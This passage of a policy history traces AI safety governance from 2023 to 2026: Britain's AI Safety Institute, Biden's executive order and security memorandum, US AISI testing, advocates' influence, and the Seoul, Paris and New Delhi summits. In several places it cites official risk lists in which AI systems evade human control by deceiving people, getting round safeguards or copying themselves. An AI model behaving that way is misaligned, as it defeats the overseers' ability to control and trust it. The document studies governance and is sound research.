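When the taskforce became the institute, its research team became the core of the new staff, and Hogarth remained chair. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the capability work and, Markson reported, the task of finding new uses for AI in the public sector. The department therefore continued to pursue an advantage in AI, while the institute received most of the publicity.

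It is less clear how the money was spent. In April ministers had said they would spend the £100 million on model infrastructure and procurement. By October Sunak was describing it as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". The official papers do not divide the sum between the taskforce's three jobs, so the change may have been partly in the spending and partly in how the government described it. TIME later reported that the institute itself had £100 million in public funding, which suggests that much of the money went with the safety team, unless TIME was repeating the headline figure. In the institute's founding paper, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, but gave no amount.

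Concern about extinction did not reduce spending elsewhere. In the Royal Society speech, Sunak listed almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers and a further £100 million for using AI to find treatments for incurable diseases. Some of the computing served both safety and capability, because the institute was to have priority access to the government's new AI research machines. Sunak also presented safety as an economic policy, saying that by leading in safe AI, Britain would attract more of the jobs and investment that the technology would bring. Donelan had made the same argument in April about ordinary unreliability, and Sunak now extended it to frightening risks.

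### Who persuaded Sunak

Sunak explained his policy in October by saying that leaders had a responsibility to take the risks of AI seriously when so many of its biggest developers were warning about them. That explanation gives company heads much of the credit for the policy, and they had direct access to him. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Hassabis also advised the next government, which adopted a different policy. The magazine reports that he was the guest at a cabinet meeting in November 2024 where the government agreed its commitment to AI.

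Critics saw a more organised influence. Byline Times (2023) reported on effective altruists in and around the taskforce, focusing on Christiano. He had worked at OpenAI and had advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. His research group became one of the government's partners for the summit. Byline Times asked the department whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but it did not reply.

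*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, examined commercial ties instead. It reported that an adviser was on leave from Entrepreneur First, an investment firm, and that two co-founders of DeepMind had invested in the firm. These accusations point to different motives. Someone who fears extinction wants governments to restrain AI companies, whereas an investor may want governments to leave the companies alone, and a prime minister could hear from both.

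The ties are evidence of access, but they do not show who changed Sunak's mind. Ministers announced Christiano's advisory role in September, three months after the taskforce had turned towards safety. They had named Clifford as an adviser in April, when they presented the taskforce mainly as a source of growth, so his presence alone cannot explain why its purpose changed in June. Sunak's later contact with Anthropic cannot explain the change either, since the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) records a request, made two years afterwards, for advice about a paid job.

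The critics received only partial answers. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, which addressed his financial interests but not the charge that advocates had too much influence. Open Philanthropy answered similar complaints during a later American dispute, but its reply does not settle what happened in Downing Street. It told Fortune (2025) that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work".

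The timing still makes it likely that the warnings mattered. Within eight weeks of announcing a programme for growth, Sunak had adopted the language of the extinction statement and made safety research the taskforce's main job. He kept giving the warnings as his reason, even though he also called loss of control the most unlikely of the dangers. Hosting the world's first AI safety summit gave him an international role that no other government had yet claimed, which may have made him readier to accept the warnings. Private advice from that May and June would show how much each consideration mattered.

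### A movement in both directions

Britain's first response doesn't fit the claim that warnings led governments to pursue AI advantage. The government already had a programme to build national capability, and the warnings helped turn its best-known team towards testing for danger. Safety advocates thereby gained the use of staff, and probably money, that ministers had first intended for competitiveness. If the warnings had stimulated the pursuit of advantage, we would expect a bigger push for a British frontier model. Sunak instead handed the capability work to a ministry and spent his own effort on a summit that included China.

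British ministers wanted a leading role in AI throughout, and in 2023 they could get one through safety. If another route to growth or influence looked better later, the same ambition could lead them away from safety even if the warnings had no effect. This is a simpler explanation for movement in both directions than a delayed effect of the warnings. Such an effect is still possible, since ministers may have learned the strategic value of frontier AI from the institute they had founded to contain its dangers, but the evidence for it would have to come from later years.

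Reversing course would also be fairly easy. Sunak had set up the institute without defining its purpose in law, and his government had promised funding only as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

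## The United States in 2023 and 2024: safety testing as a national-security task

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. British ministers were about to create a separate institute for safety testing and leave work on national capability in a ministry. Biden's order covered both, as did his national security memorandum a year later. By the time he left office, defence and intelligence agencies had joined the testing of frontier models, and officials said that one purpose of the testing was American leadership.

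### What companies had to report

The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles. The first is that AI must be safe and secure, and the second is that innovation and competition should allow the United States to lead in it. The rest concern workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, and the government's role abroad and use of AI. Biden wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". This resembles the argument that stimulus predicts, because Biden treats a fact about the technology as a reason to lead. But fast progress is not the same as danger, and he also wanted to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

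The strictest rules in Biden's order applied to what he called dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. He gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. Biden therefore put losing control of AI, which the advocates feared, in the same list as weapons.

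Nobody can test a model's abilities before training it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and power. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

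Companies had to tell the government about any current or planned training, who held the finished model's weights, and how they protected both from theft and attack. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries to find a model's flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. They did not need a licence to train a model or permission to release it.

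Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described as a Cold War law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. Mercatus was critical, and pointed out that worries about discrimination and lost jobs had also driven the order. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden had to use an existing power, and the one he chose required him to describe safety reports as a matter of national defence. His advisers therefore had a legal reason to talk about security, whatever they believed about extinction.

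Biden's order also told the Department of Commerce, under a separate emergency-powers law, to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyber attacks. The threshold was again 10^26 operations, so officials could use the same measure to look for dangerous models at home and to watch rivals abroad. The department named the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had issued the 2022 chip controls, as one of the offices that would carry out the order.

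### A small institute and its first agreements

Later that week the US Department of Commerce announced US AISI to help it carry out its duties under the order. The department said the institute would develop standards and tests, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give outside researchers places to test models. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, linked the institute to Biden's wish to make the country "a global leader on innovative, safe, and responsible AI".

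The institute started with little money. In January 2024 two Republican and two Democratic senators asked their colleagues for $10 million to establish it, calling it a "strategic imperative" and a cost-effective way for the United States to keep its lead in AI innovation (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation*, 2024). That year's spending bill then provided "up to $10 million" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*). Sunak had announced £100 million for the British taskforce.

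In April 2024 more than 80 organisations, companies and universities asked Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work. The Federation of American Scientists led the appeal with the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, and BSA, a lobby group for software companies. They supported NIST's request for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing across the agency (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). Safety advocates and software companies could both support a testing body that had no power over companies.

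Raimondo chose a White House aide, Elizabeth Kelly, as director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute. A colleague called Kelly a "key contributor" to the executive order (Department of Commerce). In April 2024 Raimondo made Paul Christiano, one of the best-known people worried about losing control of AI, the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had advised the British taskforce and once put the chance that AI would end in doom for humanity at 50%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* described his new job as testing frontier models for "capabilities of national security concern".

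His colleagues had other interests. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, had run research programmes for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a political philosopher from Stanford, was to bring in the views of civil society. The Department of Commerce reported a year after the order that the institute also had a consortium of about 280 members.

On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The companies had reason to favor a voluntary arrangement at the time.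 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) described the deals as coming amid a growing push to reduce catastrophic risk through regulation, including a controversial California measure.

### The memorandum of October 2024

In the executive order, Biden had already told his national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff to oversee a memorandum that would guide the "continued adoption" of AI for national security and address its use by adversaries. He therefore planned wider military use before he had a safety institute. He signed the memorandum, which ran to nearly 40 pages, on 24 October 2024, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

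In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world's development of safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security, and to build a stable international framework for governing AI. In the introduction, he cited radar and nuclear propulsion as technologies that American security agencies had pioneered "to gain a decisive edge". He warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless the government acted with "responsible speed".

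Much of the memorandum is industrial policy. Biden declared it a national-security priority to help highly skilled foreign AI workers enter the country. He told officials to speed up permits for data centres and the power lines that serve them, and to assess the competitive strengths of American AI companies. He also wanted intelligence agencies to pay more attention to foreign threats against those companies, and listed model weights among the possible targets of theft. These measures sought AI advantage, since their purpose was to preserve the American lead.

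One of Biden's reasons for wanting that lead was the danger of AI itself. He wrote that American technological leadership would help like-minded countries "collectively mitigate the risks of AI misuse and accidents". This is better evidence for stimulus than anything Sunak said in 2023, because it presents risk as a reason to stay ahead. But the same passage also mentions economic growth, military uses and stopping the spread of digital authoritarianism, and the 2021 commission had made the case for leading without relying on any concern about losing control of AI.

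American officials had also begun to want frontier models in particular. The commission had treated AI as a broad field, whereas Biden asked how "this current AI paradigm specifically" could transform national security. He directed defence, energy and intelligence agencies to build, where appropriate, computing centres able to run frontier AI. He attributed the change to the rise of large language models and to the computing power and expertise that private companies had gathered. Commercial success is enough to explain the officials' interest, though the warnings may have added to it.

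The clauses on testing made US AISI the main point of contact between the government and AI developers for voluntary tests before and after release. If companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days. The tests had to cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, and the ability to automate the building of other models with these capabilities. Tests for discrimination and for risks to privacy and free expression were to take place "as appropriate".

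The institute would send its findings to the developer, the president's national security adviser and other agencies as needed. It would report to the president at least once a year on what it had found and whether the companies' remedies had worked. Other agencies had to share their safety results with the institute within 30 days. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would run secret tests of how much models could help with cyber attacks. The Energy Department would do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers.

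Biden made each agency, rather than the institute, responsible for evaluating whether it should use a model for national security. On paper, Christiano's staff would find out what a criminal or foreign enemy could do with a model, and a military buyer would decide whether the Pentagon should have it. But both might need to measure the same ability. Officials saw this difficulty in biology and chemistry, where they asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake secret tests for work on offensive weapons.

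The memorandum promised agencies faster purchasing and approval of AI, but required each agency to have a chief AI officer, an inventory of its high-impact uses, protection for whistleblowers and a list of prohibited activities. An agency could waive some of the safeguards for high-impact uses when critical missions required it. *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) quotes the administration as aiming to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI" for national security.

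Like the British founding paper, the memorandum includes malicious use in AI safety, so testing whether a model could help someone make nerve gas counted as safety work even when an intelligence agency ran the test. The Biden administration could therefore give most of its testing a national-security purpose while keeping the word "safety" in official titles.

Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, read the memorandum as proof that Biden took the threat of losing the global AI race seriously. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* argued that safety had always come first under Biden, and that his officials were slow to make policy to secure the American lead. The reporting rules did come a year before the memorandum, but the chip controls had come a year before those rules. Biden's order on AI infrastructure, issued in his last week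 in office (Federal Register, 2025), still joined safety with the American lead, describing a competitive AI industry as a priority of both the 2023 order and the memorandum.

### Defence agencies join the testing

On 20 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, US AISI formed and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The first members were the Defense Department (including its AI office and the NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to work together on developing tests, assessing risks and red-teaming, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

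There were practical reasons to include national-security agencies in the taskforce. A civilian standards agency has few people who know how to build a nuclear weapon, and it can't ask a model classified questions on an ordinary computer. Testing whether a chatbot can help someone build such a weapon therefore has to involve the people who make them. An advocate who cared only about preventing catastrophe might have designed a similar taskforce.

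But the planned tests went beyond catastrophic risk to include "conventional military capabilities", which the memorandum had not named among the institute's subjects. If tests showed that a model could improve the planning of an air raid, the Pentagon would learn what both an enemy and its own pilots might gain from it. NIST said the work would help "maintain American leadership in AI development" and stop adversaries from misusing American technology. Raimondo called safe AI an economic priority as well as a national-security one.

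TRAINS is weak evidence for redirection. An institute founded for safety now served a wider aim and shared its methods with defence agencies, but the executive order that led to the institute had already addressed weapons, cyber attacks and American leadership together. The announcement also does not show that any agency used a safety test to improve a weapon.

Most of these testing arrangements existed only as instructions when Biden left office. The memorandum's deadlines for new tests all fell after 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the executive order, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Trump's officials recast the institute that June.

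### What advocates contributed

In October 2023, before Biden signed the order, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research organisation with long-standing ties to the American military, for work on AI and biosecurity.

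Todd Young, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, three of the four senators who later asked in a letter for US AISI's first $10 million, each had a Horizon fellow in their office. This doesn't show that a fellow suggested the letter. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement" in AI policy, and Heinrich's office said he made his own decisions. Rounds's office did not answer.

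Politico also described lobbying by Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in Biden's White House. In April 2023 he circulated a plan for Congress to require licences for advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wanted to "constrain the proliferation" of such systems, a phrase familiar from nuclear arms control. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, especially from biological weapons. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said that this and other testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

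RAND's role in the order became public that December. A second Politico article called its researchers "a driving force" behind the reporting rules, according to a summary reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023). The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) gave more detail in a hostile letter to Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive. The senator cited Politico's report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting rules. The senator also claimed that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony, but did not list them.

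The letter accused RAND and the administration of using AI safety to censor Americans, and called NIST's standards "woke". Trump's commerce secretary later made a similar complaint about censorship when he recast the institute. Republican hostility to the word "safety" therefore came partly from the quarrel over social media, which had little to do with extinction or China.

Those named in the reports disputed how much influence the money had bought. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but said they need not share any particular worldview.

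RAND said that its funders could not influence its findings. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), a RAND spokesperson said that its job was to research critical topics and share the results, and that it had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. RAND has also denied that Matheny himself had a role in writing the order.

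Other AI researchers complained that the network's main effect was to distract Congress. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that talk of existential danger would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and that licences would protect the biggest companies. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and help smaller ones. Biden's order required reports instead of licences, so Alstott did not get the strongest measure he had asked for.

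### Who chose the language of security

There is good evidence that advocates used security arguments, but little evidence that they did so to disguise other concerns. Alstott testified at a hearing on threats to national security, and biological weapons were the example most likely to worry the senators. Such weapons are also a real catastrophic risk, so he did not need to change his subject to interest the senators. Nobody named in these reports has said that they chose security language to win support.

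Some of the people involved had wanted for years both to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. Matheny founded CSET, a Georgetown University think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy, before working on technology and national security for Biden. While in the White House, he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan helped design the 2022 chip controls. When the newspaper asked him about conflicts of interest, he said he had pursued both aims throughout his career.

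If he meant it, at least one influential official wanted both safety and an American lead from the start, which complicates the claim that officials took a safety programme and turned it towards competition. A funder worried about catastrophe had supported the think tank he came from, so money meant to reduce risk may have helped put people who also wanted an American lead into positions of power. That was happening by 2021, well before the public warnings.

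Officials had their own reasons for using the same language. Biden needed a defence law to make companies report, and the senators who requested funding for the institute presented it as a way to keep American leadership. The press reports about RAND concern the order, and they do not credit RAND with the memorandum's clauses on military purchasing or faster adoption, which continued what the national-security commission had proposed in 2021. Advocates probably had the most influence on the reporting rules and the tests for dangerous abilities, while powerful people in government already wanted to use AI and lead in it.

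Treating safety testing as a national-security task helped its advocates while Biden was in office. The memorandum listed tests for autonomous behaviour, which might otherwise have seemed like science fiction to a defence official, alongside chemical weapons and cyber attacks. But much of the work now depended on national-security officials, who would decide with the next president which of those dangers still mattered.

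## The summits after Bletchley: Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Bletchley Park meeting was the first of four international AI summits in little more than two years. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit ended with a published text, so it is fairly easy to tell when the subject changed.

### Seoul: a wider agenda that kept the dangers

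South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, which no longer had the word "safety" in its title. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals", according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They used "inclusivity" to mean sharing the benefits of AI and narrowing the gap between those who can use digital technology and those who can't.

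The old aim remained alongside the two new ones. The next day, the EU and ministers from 27 countries, including India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United States, signed a longer statement that described two "severe risks" from frontier AI. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Both dangers had appeared in the founding paper of Britain's institute.

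The ministers also wanted to agree on the point at which a risk becomes severe. One threshold, for example, might be a model's ability to guide an untrained person through every step of making a nerve agent. They planned to develop these thresholds with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, signed neither Seoul text.

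Companies promised more than governments did. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the French summit. Each would set thresholds for severe risks, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. If a company could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

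Read literally, that was a promise to stop, but it was voluntary. Each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. Companies could also change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly.

The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), a short annex to the leaders' declaration, set out a "shared ambition" to build an international network for research on AI safety. Its members might exchange tests, share information about models and monitor accidents. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In late 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety"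 but fits most of the technical work the leaders proposed in 2024.

### Paris: a summit for investors

In the Seoul declaration, leaders looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit" in France. This was more than five months before Trump won back the presidency, so his victory did not cause France to drop "safety" from the title. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* reports that Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy on AI, later said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and could therefore hold people back.

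The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the hosts' three objectives: to give many people access to independent, safe and reliable AI, to make AI less harmful to the environment, and to make its global governance effective and inclusive. Discussions covered public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and governance. Catastrophic risk could have come up under trust or governance, but France did not list it as a separate subject.

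Paris was also much larger than Bletchley. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, whereas the British had capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries. The size made agreement harder but suited the French hosts, who wanted to attract investors.

On the evening of 10 February, Macron told his audience that companies and funds would confirm €109 billion of investment in French AI. The money was private, both French and foreign, and would be spent over several years, according to his speech in Vie publique's *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Much of it would pay for data centres. He said that France had found 35 sites for them and could power them with low-carbon nuclear electricity. He declared, "We are back in the race now," and promised to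 speed up permits as France had sped up the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral.

Macron's stated aim was to "reduce the gap" with countries that were ahead, so France was seeking competitiveness and some independence from foreign suppliers more than a lead over other states. He urged European firms to buy European technology, but also said that France wanted to work with American, Chinese and Indian companies. He did not mention extinction, weapons or loss of control in the speech. The stimulus explanation predicts that he would cite such dangers as a reason for France to have its own AI, but his reasons were economic. The French government also already had a national AI strategy in 2018.

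CSIS reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called leadership in AI "up for grabs" and announced that the Commission would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that more than 60 European companies and investors had pledged. Three-quarters of the €200 billion was therefore private money, so the total doesn't measure how much European governments had decided to spend.

### Vance's speech

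JD Vance, the American vice president, said on 11 February that he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His four main points were that the Trump administration would keep American AI the world's "gold standard", oppose excessive regulation, keep AI free from ideological bias and censorship, and use it to create jobs. To "safeguard America's advantage", it would also ensure that companies built the most powerful systems in the United States with American chips.

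The best-known line in JD Vance's speech is "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). But he also said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025).

Vance openly wanted AI advantage, mostly for the reasons that displacement predicts: growth, jobs and the cost of regulation. He did mention a foreign danger, and CSIS quotes his warning about authoritarian regimes that "weaponize AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda". But American officials had worried about this for years, and it was not what scientists and company heads had warned Sunak about in 2023.

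Vance and the European leaders disagreed more about which rules to keep and how Europe should treat American companies than about whether to pursue AI. Macron had promised the evening before Vance's speech to simplify regulation, and von der Leyen, who spoke straight after Vance, also talked about action and optimism. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), called Vance's speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, which suggests a wider disagreement than there was.

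### The final statement and the two refusals

Most governments at the Paris summit signed a text of six numbered paragraphs, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", as well as open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. They praised the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks they specifically promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading material. They did not mention biological weapons or systems that escape human control. They also gave no thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them by then.

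The official documents no longer describe catastrophic harm or make new promises to prevent it. CSIS judged that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from them, although one passage still says that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety".

The Canadian copy of the Paris summit statement lists 58 states, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 signatories. The United States and Britain did not sign, and Law Gazette described their reasons as apparently contrary.

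The American government gave no official reason, but CSIS reports that it objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Those objections are consistent with Vance's speech.

A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", and denied that Britain's refusal to sign was linked to the American one.

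This explanation is open to doubt. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from a member of the House of Lords, repeated the explanation almost word for word and gave no example of a missing passage. She pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had not rejected the whole summit. The objection also fits the text of the statement, which does not discuss national security. Ministers may have held the objection sincerely and still welcomed the chance to avoid a public split with Washington.

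### A retreat, or a wider view of risk?

Critics saw Paris as a retreat from safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argued that the summit had "pivoted to boosterism" when it should have built on the consensus begun at Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, urged countries not to sign the summit's statement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS.

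Others thought the Bletchley agenda had been too narrow, and some said so well before the Paris summit. Pouget (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation in Washington, wrote in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the summit could take a different approach, but that France first needed to refine its vision. After the summit, eTrade for all published an account calling it a success. The account described a "deliberate reduction in ambition" and a new balance among the risks under discussion, with more attention to jobs, development, energy and the public good.

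Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* welcomed the change more bluntly, arguing that fears of extinction had "always been a distraction from the real and urgent risks". But its examples of real risks were non-experts making chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and new kinds of cyber attack, and it praised the British and American institutes for testing models for these abilities before release. Ministers in Seoul had described weapons among the severe risks, but the Paris statement does not mention them. The article's argument is therefore also a reason to regret at least part of what happened in Paris.

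The Seoul summit also shows that a host could widen the agenda without leaving out catastrophic risk. Ministers discussed small businesses, workers' skills, energy use and developing countries, and still wrote two detailed paragraphs on weapons and loss of control. The wish to cover more subjects explains why the Paris summit included jobs and energy, but not why its signatories left those dangers out. Bouverot's view that safety talk held people back is a better explanation, as is Macron's wish to please investors. The number of participants may also have mattered, since a text that dozens of governments must accept tends to lose its specific passages.

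The Paris summit did little about AI's present harms either. The signatories launched a platform for public-interest AI, agreed to create a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and welcomed another observatory on its energy use. CSIS found few concrete actions and no substantial environmental commitments. If the hosts had mainly wanted to shift attention from distant dangers to nearer ones, we would expect firmer promises about the nearer ones. Macron was much more definite about data centres, electricity and faster permits.

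France did widen the agenda, and began doing so before Trump's return, but competition for investment still shaped the result. This is a mild case of redirection, because Sunak had started the summits in response to warnings about catastrophe, and Macron used the Paris summit to promote French industry. The warnings helped provide his audience, but nothing suggests that they made him want data centres.

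### What became of the promises

The companies did better than the governments. By March 2025 four more had joined the original 16, and 12 companies had published policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American research group that tests AI models. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes at least ten of the original 16. But several companies had started publishing such policies in September 2023, before the Seoul agreement, so the agreement does not deserve credit for all of them.

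Most of the original signatories produced the policies they had promised, but this doesn't show that any company would hold back a profitable model, which was the most demanding part of the agreement. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, welcomed new policies from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI but asked what had happened to Mistral, the host country's best-known developer. In his speech to investors, Macron had celebrated Mistral's new agreement with the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën. According to CSIS, none of the companies that had complied presented its framework at the summit, and they used the stage to show new products instead.

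The *International AI Safety Report* also arrived on time and received little official attention. Ministers in Seoul had noted an interim version and looked forward to the final one before the French summit. Bengio and more than a hundred contributors published it a week before the leaders met. Wildeford highlighted its finding that methods for managing AI risk were still immature but that progress was possible. He complained that the report got only a side event at the summit.

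Governments at the Paris summit did not mention the report in their final statement or base their agreement on it, although they reaffirmed their commitment to create a separate scientific panel at the United Nations. Bengio discussed the findings at many of the events around the main meeting, and CSIS found lively debate at these events about losing control of AI. The scientific work that began at Bletchley continued, and a second edition of the report appeared in February 2026.

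### New Delhi: development first

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The choice of host affected the subject. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Indian organisers concentrated on economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability, under the slogan "People, Planet and Progress".

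The declaration opens with a Sanskrit principle that the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Participants then declare that AI will fulfil its promise only if humanity shares the benefits. The draft that EU governments received on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already had this opening, so the wording was not a last-minute compromise after stronger language about danger had failed.

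The rest of the declaration has seven themes, which the hosts called chakras. They include access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and human capital (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). Risk appears mainly under a theme about secure and trusted systems, and no theme is devoted to catastrophic risk. The principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.

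*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* also described the event as a showcase for India's hope of becoming a counterweight to the United States and China. Nolan's headline listed a "$200 billion boost" alongside the declaration as results of the summit. As in Paris, the host combined a message about sharing AI with an effort to strengthen its own position. The development agenda may still have been sincere, since a country can want AI to benefit poor people and also want more of the industry at home.

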